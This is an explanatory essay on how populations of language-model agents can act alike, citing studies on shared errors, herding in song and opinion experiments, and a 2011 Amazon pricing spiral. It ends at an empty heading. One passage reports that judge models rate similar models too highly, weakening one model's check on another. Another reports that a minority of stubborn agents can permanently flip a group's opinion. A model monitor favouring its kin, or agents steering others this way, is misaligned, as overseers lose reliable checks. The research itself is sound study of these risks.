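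When liquidity is thin, meaning few traders are willing to buy, each sale moves the price further. If the price impact in the 10% example doubled, the gain would rise from 0.5 to 1 with no change in the agents. Liquidity often shrinks during a fall, so the gain may rise as the fall continues.

If agents instead respond to a fall by buying, the gain is negative, and a gain of −0.5 would shrink a 1% fall to 0.67%. Agents that share a tendency to buy stocks they judge underpriced could therefore steady a market, as long as those judgments are correct.

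The two quantities also have different remedies. Mixing the four model families in the example reduces the standard deviation of the average error by about 16%. Lowering the gain from 0.8 to 0.76 reduces the total move by nearly the same proportion. So when the gain is high, a modest change in selling rules can matter more than changing model suppliers.

### What stops the growth

In the formula, each extra sale moves the price by the same amount. Kohli instead uses the square-root law, a pattern found in research on large orders, where selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. The gain then falls as sales accumulate, which limits the cascade.

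The square-root law prevents runaway falls but can make smaller ones worse. Suppose that in the 10% example, selling 1% of the market still lowers the price by 2.5%, but impact now follows this law. If the agents hold 20% of the market, a 1% initial fall ends at about 4.3%, whereas before it had no limit. If they hold 10%, it ends at 2.9%, up from 2%, because small sales now move the price more than in the original example.

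This protection depends on buyers staying in the market. When buyers withdrew sharply under stress in a variant of Kohli's simulations, one of the three markets collapsed despite the square-root law.

### The $23 million book

In 2011, two sellers on Amazon produced a loop gain above 1. The price of a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Used copies had recently started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the cause by watching the prices change daily, as he explains in the AI Incident Database's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

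Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Together, the two steps multiplied bordeebook's price by about 1.268 each day. At that rate, a price of $135 passes $23 million in about 51 days.

Each rule made sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and charged enough to buy profnath's copy if an order came in. Either rule would have been harmless against a rival with a fixed price, so testing the two programs separately would have revealed no problem. If profnath had undercut its rival by 25%, the price would have fallen by about 5% a day.

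The spiral came entirely from each program's reaction to the other. The sellers did not react to any common news, and their strategies were different, so neither a common shock nor a shared disposition explains it. The case is weaker evidence about financial markets, because a listed price can rise for weeks without a sale, whereas a stock's price usually moves through trades that need both a buyer and a seller.

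On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. UPI (2011) reported Eisen's view that an Amazon employee had probably corrected the prices by hand, while Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, attributed the correction to profnath. At least one of the pricing rules seems to have been left running, because the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April.

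## How alike language models are

A group of 1,000 agents can act like three independent decision-makers or like several hundred, depending on how often their models err in the same direction. Researchers have measured this mainly by asking many models the same questions separately.

Kim, Garg and colleagues made the largest comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They took multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. On HELM, a Stanford collection of test results, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched 33% of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time. Chance agreement there was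 about 13%, because most questions had ten options.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared feature added to a pair's agreement, with the other features held fixed.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models well above average in accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

"Well above average" means one standard deviation above average, and the figures are sums of the separate accuracy terms in the regression. On Hugging Face, a pair of models from the same company with the same architecture gains about 14 points, far more than it gains from accuracy. On HELM, accuracy matters much more than the company. This may be because Hugging Face includes many adapted versions of a few base models, while HELM mostly covers models that larger companies released themselves.

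Models from different companies can also share an origin. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. This match is hard to explain unless one model derives from the other or both derive from a third. If so, the regression counts closely related models as unrelated, and the small effect it finds for a shared company understates the effect of shared lineage.

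### What counts as chance

Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a similarity score that corrects for this:

κ = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp)

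The observed agreement, *c*obs, is the average chance that the two models give the same answer if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement, *c*exp, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If every question has *m* options and the models' average probabilities of a right answer are *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

*c*exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*m* − 1)

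The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. With four options and 70% accuracy, the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. Two such models that agree on 76% of questions score (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected from their accuracy, and 1 means they always agree.

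This correction doesn't account for differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose half the questions on a four-option test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 95% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones right. Suppose also that their answers to any single question are independent, and that their wrong answers fall evenly across the three wrong options. The models will still agree on about 58% of questions, rather than the 41% that their overall accuracy of 60% predicts, and they will score 0.28.

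In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face data using a model from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct response is Φ(*aθ* + *d*). θ is a language model's ability, *d* is how easy the item is, *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is an S-shaped curve. They treated each answer option as its own item, so a tempting wrong option could count as difficult. On HELM, this change removed much of the excess agreement and made some of it slightly negative.

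The same method can also hide real similarity. It infers difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question looks hard if they all make the same mistake on it. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations looked like noise, though these models probably share designs and training data. The correlations appeared once they added models from other companies. The HELM results therefore do not establish how much similarity remains after allowing for difficulty.

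Hugging Face's models are more varied and gave a clearer result. They formed two clusters that neither overall accuracy nor strength in particular subjects explained well. The clusters more closely matched shared origins, such as a common contributor, model family or development process. This result, from the paper most sceptical of earlier measurements, supports the view that lineage matters.

Which remedy to choose depends on why the agents agree. Switching some agents to another model could help a lot if only one family of models misreads a headline, but not if the headline would mislead almost any reader.

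Forecasting tests have their own baseline problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on each of 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro describes the models as "a single oracle with noise". The formula for the effective number of independent decision-makers gives about 1.2 for the three models.

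But an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If two forecasters independently picked random numbers between 0 and 1 on questions of which half resolve "yes", their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75. The outcome contributes a variance of 1/4 to both forecasters' errors, and each random forecast adds 1/12, so the correlation is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12). A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of a shared disposition.

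All three models erred in the same direction, rating "yes" too likely by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The use of a single prompt wording might have caused some of this bias. Spiro also found that the models were most biased on the topics where human forecasters had been most biased before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the models learned the bias from human writing. But that comparison covers only five topics, and the match disappeared in later questions.

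### Whether stronger models are more alike

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band. They left out pairs from the same developer, so that companies building new models from their old ones could not produce the result. Similarity still rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary check suggested that using a different type of network might not be enough to avoid it. They found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not explain the trend. This conclusion seems partly at odds with the HELM reanalysis, but it concerns why stronger models are more alike, whereas the reanalysis concerns how alike models are in the first place.

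Similarity between models also weakens the common safeguard of having a second model check the first. Goel and colleagues tested nine judge models and found that each gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models because the judges accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. A trading firm that has one model review another's orders may therefore catch fewer mistakes than it expects.

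These tests used exam questions, but Ross and colleagues tested trading decisions, in an experiment separate from their simulated market. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied a stock's recent trend, its volatility, analysts' views and the gap between its price and its value. Each model answered each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicted its trades from the price gap. They subtracted the prediction to get the model's residual, the part of its trades that does not correct the price. They then correlated the residuals for all 21 pairs of models and tested whether capability or a shared provider predicted the correlations.

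Capability showed a strong relationship, whether measured by people's votes on chatbot answers (*p* = 0.001) or by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (*p* < 0.001). Together with the provider variable, it explained 47% of the variation when measured by votes and 58% when measured by MMLU-Pro. A shared provider had no detectable effect in either case (*p* = 0.39 and 0.28). The correlated part of the remainders was about half of a single model's variance, so even a very large group of such models would count as only about two independent ones.

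The experiment by Ross and colleagues is too small to support their conclusion that using more providers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the main text refers to seven, which would leave only three pairs of models from the same provider. A sample of three pairs could easily miss a sizeable effect, and none of the pairs consists of two copies of the same model, which is the case that matters most for a monoculture.

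The capability result also rests on less data than the 21 pairs of models suggest. Each model belongs to six pairs, so one unusual model can shift six correlations. An ordinary regression treats the pairs as independent and so overstates how certain the result is. A better test would be to shuffle the capability scores among the seven models many times and count how often a relationship this strong appears by chance.

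Even if the relationship is real, it may have causes other than stronger models sharing more biases. Weak models may be erratic, and random variation in a model's trades lowers its correlation with every other model. Averaging five answers removes only part of that variation. The remainders also contain reactions to trends, volatility and analysts' views, which competent traders might share for good reason. And if every model stops increasing its orders once the price gap is large, a straight line will miss that bend and leave it in all their remainders.

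The panel is therefore best read as a small trading example of a trend that Kim, Goel and their colleagues found in much larger samples, and it provides little evidence about lineage.

### Copies compared with different models

The clearest evidence on copies comes from *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), in which 16 models and 301 people named things such as a city, a colour or a month. One group of people only had to give a valid answer. A second group earned a reward for matching an unseen partner, and a third for differing. The models received the same three sets of instructions, without real money, and answered each question 50 times. The table shows how often two answers matched.

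| | Two people | Two different models | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 36% | 58% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 8% | 27% |

The models did respond to the rewards. In the third task, their written reasoning usually described searching for an obscure answer, a sensible plan that works badly between copies because they tend to find the same one. Results varied widely among models. Copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time when they should have differed, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched only 11% of the time.

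The models knew enough answers to match less often. When Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time. Raising the randomness of the models' output also helped, though people still did better. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy reduced matches by only about two percentage points.

This resembles a market in which agents lose money by crowding into the same trade. Each copy may recognise that the trade is crowded and look for a less obvious one, but many may then choose the same alternative. The analogy is limited because naming a city requires no analysis and the copies that named cities had identical instructions. Giving each copy a persona with its own age, job and education reduced matching, much as clients' differing circumstances do in Kohli's formula.

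The gap between copies and different models is also why market shares matter. In the figures Kohli used for investment advice, one company has about 80% of chatbot use. If all that company's users had the same model, two randomly chosen chatbot users would both have it 64% of the time. At the average rates in the table, their models would match about 20% of the time when they should differ. With five equally popular models, the figure would be about 12%.

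Chatbot market shares are only a rough guide to this risk. A company can offer several models under one name, and a bank may buy its trading systems from a different supplier than the one its customers use for advice. The relevant measure is the share of trading, lending or shopping decisions that depend on one underlying model.

### When likeness does harm

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers' rankings were unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would receive no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none.

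Hedden and Raghavan question whether such exclusion matters much if it does not change how many people get jobs. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without work whether employers use one algorithm or many. Using different algorithms can even leave out someone whom every algorithm ranks second, because each employer hires a different first choice.

Kim and colleagues' other simulations partly support this reply. When each employer could hire only one person, successful applicants got jobs they liked better if all employers used the same model. Employers hired the best people when they used the latest model from each AI company. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

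The reply applies less well to a sell-off, because no fixed quota limits how many agents sell, and each extra sale can lower the price for the rest.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm may explore too little. A good option that does badly by chance in its first few trials may never be tried again, because everyone relies on the same record. For example, shopping agents could overlook a new seller after a few poor reviews. The harm would build up slowly, without any sudden joint action.

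### Lineage or capability

Lineage best explains similarity among copies and close relatives. Copies of a model match far more often than different models do, models with the same architecture share more errors, and models on Hugging Face cluster by origin. Among models that different companies developed separately, capability predicts similarity better than which company made them.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a company name captures only part of a model's lineage. Rival developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods to make their models helpful. A stronger model may have absorbed more of that common material, in which case capability partly measures shared lineage. Stronger models may also get closer to the truth and be left with the same few hard cases. None of these studies varied capability while controlling for what the models had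 learned from, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

Theoretical work suggests that shared training data can lead models to make the same errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by randomness in training from errors caused by gaps in the data. Retraining on the same data with new random choices can fix the first kind but generally not the second, because every model lacks the same information. If the shared training text contains almost nothing about one type of market crisis, models from several companies could all misjudge it.

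Replacing copies of one model with different models should therefore reduce shared mistakes, but strong models from rival companies will probably still make many of the same ones.

### Why the same answer can come at different times

These tests recorded what each model answered, but what happens in a market also depends on when agents act. An agent's timing depends on its data feed, how often it checks the market, how long its model takes to answer and whether it splits large orders. The deployer sets most of these, so two copies of one model can reach the same decision an hour apart, and two unrelated models can trade in the same second if both run at the market's close.

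Suppose 1,000 copies would all sell after reading a certain headline. If the headline triggers every agent immediately, all 1,000 sales arrive together. If each agent instead checks the news once an hour, with the checks spread evenly over the hour, about 17 sell per minute. If new buyers also arrive steadily, so that each sale stops affecting the price after five minutes, only about 83 sales, or 8% of the agents, affect the price at any moment. This is well below the 24% tipping point in the steepness-20 example.

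This protection disappears if the price does not recover between sales. Each sale then lowers the price further, and an agent that checks late in the hour sees a much lower price as well as the headline. It may sell a larger share of its holdings than it would have at the start, partly in reaction to the copies that sold before it.

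## Experiments on agents that see others' choices

In other experiments, agents see what others have chosen before they act.

### Measuring an agent's threshold

Baumann and Starnini simulated 1,000 agents on a social network, all running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The agents decided whether to share one of four political posts. Two of the posts called for limiting or stopping migration, one for defunding the police, and one for everybody's right to own a gun.

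A few randomly chosen agents share the post at the start. Each agent that follows at least one of them then receives a prompt describing it as a social media user who "tries to maximize engagement". The prompt shows the post, states that *m* of the *k* peers the agent follows support it, and asks for a yes or no answer. An agent that answers yes remains a sharer. An agent that answers no is asked again only when another peer it follows shares the post, and it has no memory of its earlier answer.

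Because the prompt contains only the post and two numbers, Baumann and Starnini could measure an agent's response outside the network. They asked the model the same question 200 times for each pair of numbers and recorded the proportion of yes answers, *f*(*m*, *k*). They did this for 147 values of *k* up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

The midpoint of the response is the fraction of an agent's contacts that must share a post before the agent becomes more likely than not to share it. This fraction was between 0.28 and 0.34 for agents with 20 contacts, depending on the post, and between 0.08 and 0.12 for agents with 152 contacts.

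That is about 6 sharers out of 20 contacts and about 15 out of 152. An agent that responded only to the fraction would have needed about 46 sharers out of 152, and one that responded only to the number would still have needed 6. The number of sharers the model needed grew more slowly than the number of contacts, so the fraction fell. Baumann and Starnini do not identify what in the model causes this. Perhaps 15 supporters seem like a lot in a prompt, regardless of the total.

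An agent may face the question several times during a cascade, so its chance of having shared builds up:

*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)]

Suppose an agent decides whether to share a post each time another of its contacts shares it. If it hasn't already shared, it does so 10% of the time after the first contact shares, 20% after the second, and 40% after the third. The chance that it has shared by the third prompt is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 57%. This agent behaves exactly as if it had drawn a fixed threshold at random before the cascade began, so identical copies of one model can act like a crowd with varied thresholds. Because only a contact's action triggers a new decision, the copies don't start acting without a prompt, unlike those in the earlier selling example, which reconsidered every minute.

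Baumann and Starnini used the measured response in an existing theory of cascades on networks. For a network with a few very well-connected agents, the predicted tipping points for the four posts were between 4% and 13% of agents sharing at the start. In the full simulations, which queried the model for every decision, they were between 6% and 15%. Good agreement is expected because the measurement included everything the simulated agents saw.

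The prediction failed badly when it ignored the number of contacts, *k*. When Baumann and Starnini averaged the response over all values of *k*, so that only the fraction of sharers mattered, the predicted tipping point on the same network fell to 1% or less. The average counted every value of *k* equally, so agents with ten or more contacts made up 94% of it but 11% of the population. A smaller fraction of sharers is enough to trigger those agents, so the average made everyone look too easy to trigger.

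### One sharer among three contacts

The posts differed most on a sparse network, where agents had two contacts on average. The last column of the table gives the predicted fraction of agents that had to start sharing a post for it to reach half the network, based on the measured response.

| Post | Chance of sharing when 1 of 2 contacts has shared | Chance when 1 of 3 has shared | Starting sharers needed |
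|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 41% | 20% | 21% |
| Stop migration | 4% | 2% | more than 30% |
| Defund the police | 69% | 23% | 19% |
| Right to own a gun | 100% | 82% | 1.6% |

Watts's cascade condition explains the last row. In this network, a link from a sharer leads to an agent with two contacts 27% of the time and to an agent with three contacts another 27%. An agent with two contacts can pass the post along one further link, and an agent with three along two. For the gun post, these agents open 0.27 × 1 × 1.00 + 0.27 × 2 × 0.82 = 0.71 new links for each link the post has crossed. Agents with more contacts raise the total to 0.79. The total is 0.33 for the police post and lower for the migration posts.

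A total of 0.79 is below one, so a chain from a single sharer still tends to die out. But if about 16 of the 1,000 agents start sharing, some of their chains reach the same agents, which then see two sharers, and the post spreads to about 73% of the network. The averaged response does not predict this cascade, because it gives an agent with one sharer among three contacts a 45% chance of sharing instead of 82%.

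Baumann and Starnini tested only four posts, using one model and one prompt, yet the number of starting sharers needed ranged from 16 to more than 300. The threshold therefore depends on the content as well as the model, and a test with one headline may be a poor guide to the next. They did not check whether a reworded gun post would spread as easily. Agents told to maximise engagement may also be more likely to follow a popular post than agents instructed by a bank or a moderator.

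### The same songs in parallel worlds

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab experiments, which tested how much a hit song's success depends on its early popularity. Participants chose among 48 songs by unknown bands. In each of two experiments, the researchers divided them among nine separate online markets, or "worlds". In eight worlds, people saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. In the ninth, they saw no counts. Success was more unequal among songs and harder to predict in the worlds with counts, especially when the site listed the most downloaded songs first.

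In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model's training data could include their popularity, and presented them as titles and lyrics. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and recommended any number of the four.

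Each model ran in 17 worlds. In one, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any recommendation counts. The other 16 had 720 agents each, who saw how many recommendations every song had received. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order (the "weak influence" condition), and eight listed the most recommended songs first ("strong influence").

All the worlds had the same songs, and choices in the world without counts already reflect the agents' shared taste. Any further change in the other worlds must therefore come from seeing the counts or the ranking.

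Hashemi and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares each song's share of recommendations in a world with counts, *p*ᵢ, with its share in the independent world, *q*ᵢ:

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

If two songs would split recommendations equally but end up with 70% and 30%, *D* is about 0.08. If they end up with 90% and 10%, it is about 0.37. Doubling the shift in recommendations makes the divergence more than four times as large.

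The models' average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The measure does not grow in proportion to the number of changed choices, so the first figure does not mean that nine times as many choices changed. The ratio was lower under strong influence because ranking the songs affected people much more than it affected the models. Even without counts, people tended to choose songs near the top of a list, while most of the models hardly did.

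Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, diverged less than non-reasoning models. Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

A large divergence could still be predictable if every world moved towards the same songs. Hashemi and colleagues therefore also measured unpredictability, the average gap between a song's shares in two worlds of the same type. Across the models, it was 2.4 percentage points under strong influence, compared with 0.3 points when agents chose independently. With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%, so a song could easily do well in one world and fail in another. Non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people.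 Reasoning models were slightly more unpredictable than people on average, though three of the five fell just below the human level under strong influence.

The first few agents often decided the outcome. For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, a song's share among the first 30 agents correlated at 0.998 with its share among the next 690, while its share in the independent world correlated at only 0.12 with its share in the worlds with counts. For GPT-5, these correlations were 0.89 and 0.82, so early choices and the songs' own appeal favored much the same songs.

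### Cascades that did not correct themselves

The clearest difference between agents and people appeared when Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half. If a cascade is correcting itself, the later half should match the independent ranking more closely. It did in 15 of the 16 human worlds. The average correlation with that ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence.

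For the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. A cascade can correct itself only if an agent's own preference can outweigh the counts, so that good songs with a slow start keep gaining recommendations. In a market, buyers who judge a fallen stock to be cheap have a similar effect. The models' cascades might have corrected themselves in a longer run, but they showed little sign of doing so within 720 agents.

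The comparison with people is only approximate, because no group of people did the models' version of the task. The Music Lab participants listened to different songs, chose how many to try, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. In the weak-influence experiment, they also saw the songs in a grid instead of a list. These differences could explain some of the gap between people and models. They don't affect the comparison between worlds with and without counts, because the same model was given the same songs in both.

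The main result also held under two changes to the set-up. Less random sampling did not reduce the effect. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four cut the average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75 but reduced unpredictability only slightly. The drop in divergence makes sense because agents can recommend only songs they have read, and a shorter reading list excludes more of the unpopular ones.

### How few agents can overturn a convention

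The songs differed in appeal, so copying could lead agents away from a better choice. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) instead uses a game in which every option is equally good. Two randomly chosen agents each name a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers its last few rounds but does not know that it belongs to a larger group.

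Populations of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from settled on one letter, usually within about 15 rounds. To test how stable this convention was, the researchers started populations with all agents agreeing on one of two letters, Q or M. They added committed agents that always named the other letter, and recorded the smallest number needed to convert all the other agents.

| Model | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
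|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

In an earlier experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was close to that, but those of the other models ranged from far below it to far above. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q even without any committed agents. The 2% figure for Llama 3 is less certain than the others because it comes from only three runs, in which the agents had a shorter memory than the other models had.

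Tests of single agents would not have revealed the preference for M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory named M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Yet all 40 of the model's populations that started without a convention settled on M. The bias appeared only after agents had a history. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this accumulated until the whole group used M.

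One critique called such results "observationally equivalent to data leakage", meaning that the models might be repeating patterns from their training text. It also called an agent's repeated choice of a word trivial. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that the critique overlooks how groups develop a bias that single agents lack and how small minorities can sway them. Leakage also matters less for the risk of cascades than for claims about how conventions arise. Agents may still tip even if they do so because they have read about similar games, though they might behave differently in an unfamiliar setting.

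Following others is sensible in this game because agents are rewarded only for matching. The game is therefore closer to the fund run described earlier, and the results do not show agents ignoring better information of their own. The results suggest that in such situations the tipping point can vary greatly between models, and even between two options that look equivalent.

### The pull of the majority

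De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how strongly agents follow a majority and how strongly they lean towards one option themselves. They showed an agent the current opinions of all the others in its group, usually 50 agents in total, and asked which of two opinions it supported. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. For almost all of them, the chance of choosing the first opinion followed a curve that can be written as

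*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β(*L* + *h*)))

Here *L* is the first opinion's lead, which runs from −1 when everyone supports the second opinion to 1 when everyone supports the first. The number β measures the pull of the majority, and *h* is the model's own leaning. This is the logistic curve from the threshold examples in another form, with a steepness of 4β and a midpoint of (1 − *h*)/2.

Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1, so that an agent facing an evenly split group picks the first opinion 60% of the time. A large group that starts evenly split will settle on the first opinion. But if more than about 60% start with the second opinion, the group will settle on that one, with about 96% support, even though every agent leans slightly toward the first. If *h* is 0.4, the group will settle on the first opinion however many agents start with the second.

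De Marzo and colleagues call a majority "misaligned" if it lasts and goes against the models' own leaning, whether or not its opinion is harmful. Such majorities could persist on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model.

A temporary push can therefore have a permanent effect. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 that was debating whether to classify people by self-identified gender or by biological sex. The group changed sides and did not change back after the stubborn agents left. When the topic was renewable or fossil energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The 35 agents made up 41% of the enlarged group, although the paper describes the number of adversaries needed as small. An attacker would need to control a far larger share of that group than of the Llama 3 agents that used the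 letter Q.

### Larger groups

An earlier study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), used meaningless letters as opinions and swapped them at random to remove any leaning toward one letter. Most models followed the majority less reliably in larger groups. The study estimated that full agreement becomes practically unattainable above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The journal version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, also puts the limit for advanced models above 1,000.

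These limits offer less protection than they seem to, because a sell-off does not require unanimity. With no leaning and a β of 1.5, a group of 1,000 agents would almost never agree completely, but about 93% of them would still end up on one side. The lasting majority disappears only when β is below 1.

Baumann and Starnini's agents needed a smaller fraction of sharers when they had more contacts. This seems to be the opposite effect of size, but the two experiments measured different features of the response curve. When agents choose between two interchangeable letters, the curve's midpoint has to be 50%, so group size can only change how steep the curve is. The midpoint can move when agents choose whether to share a post or ignore it, because those options are not interchangeable. A larger group could therefore lower the fraction of sharers that agents need in one setting and make them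 follow the majority less reliably in another.

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), group size made no clear difference. Between 55% and 65% of GPT-4o mini agents conformed in groups of 10 to 40. But the prompt told agents with a dissenting view to share their thoughts "while fitting in", which could easily hide an effect of size. Andrea Baronchelli's team at City St George's, University of London, ran the letter game at several group sizes. Baronchelli reports that the size at which behaviour changes depends on the model and on what the agents are deciding.

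### Less imitation, more shared judgment

Among the 13 models in the song experiment, those with higher scores on a general capability test diverged less from their independent choices. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. In the comparisons of separate answers, however, stronger models shared more of their mistakes. Both findings can be true because imitation and shared judgment are different parts of an agent's response.

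In the formula for majority-following, the exponent contains the sum of 2β*L*, the pull of the others, and 2β*h*, the agent's own leaning. If a weak model has a pull of 4*L* and a leaning of 0.2, its agents pick the first option 55% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 2% of the time when everyone else has picked the second. If a strong model has a pull of *L* and a leaning of 3, the corresponding figures are 95% and 88%.

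Copies of the weak model can end up choosing either option, depending on which copies chose first. Nearly all copies of the strong model choose the same option even if they never see one another's choices, so if the model's judgment is wrong, nearly all of them are wrong. Hiding the agents' choices would stop the weak model's cascades but would hardly change what the strong model's copies do.

The song experiment shows a hint of this pattern. Hashemi and colleagues measured how unequally recommendations were distributed with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song gets the same share. With no counts visible, it was 0.53 for reasoning models, 0.40 for non-reasoning models and 0.19 for people. Under strong influence, it rose to 0.72 for reasoning models and 0.84 for non-reasoning models. Copies of a reasoning model thus concentrated more on the same songs without seeing counts than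 copies of a non-reasoning model did, and seeing counts increased their concentration less. This is weak evidence of shared error because some songs may have better lyrics and the measure does not show whether different reasoning models preferred the same songs.

Stronger models sometimes imitate more than weaker ones. In the study with meaningless letters, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus followed the majority more closely than GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did. The letters gave an agent no basis for its own judgment, and its prompt contained no information except the others' opinions. Greater capability may therefore reduce imitation when a model can work out an answer and increase it when the model cannot. If so, capable trading agents would be hard to sway on a routine earnings report but might still follow one another after an event unlike anything in their training text, though none of these experiments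 tested this.

### When the others run on a different model

In the song, letter, opinion and post-sharing experiments, all the agents in each population ran on the same model. The results show that such populations can cascade, but not whether populations that mix models would cascade less often.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested part of this question by varying what an agent believed about its peers. They gave 12 open models problems with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. When the peers had no label, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% if asked to reason step by step first.

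Conformity without reasoning fell to 6.9% when models were told in the prompt that their peers came from another model family. It rose to 16.4% when they were told that the peers came from their own family, but this increase was too small to be statistically reliable. Agents that know which family their peers come from might therefore spread mistakes less readily between families than within one.

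This protection has little to do with lineage itself, because assigning the agent to an arbitrary "blue" group and its peers to a "green" one reduced conformity even more, to 4.2%. Across the three types of label, when peers from the agent's own group were wrong and a single outsider gave the correct answer, conformity rose to 21.4%. In a classic experiment with people, by contrast, one correct ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. A second model added to correct a group of copies could therefore make them hold to their mistake more firmly, at least if they answer without reasoning first.

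Labels like these could matter where agents talk to one another or read signed posts. They would matter much less to agents that watch a public price, because those agents cannot tell from a price fall which models were selling.

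## Experiments on investing and fund runs

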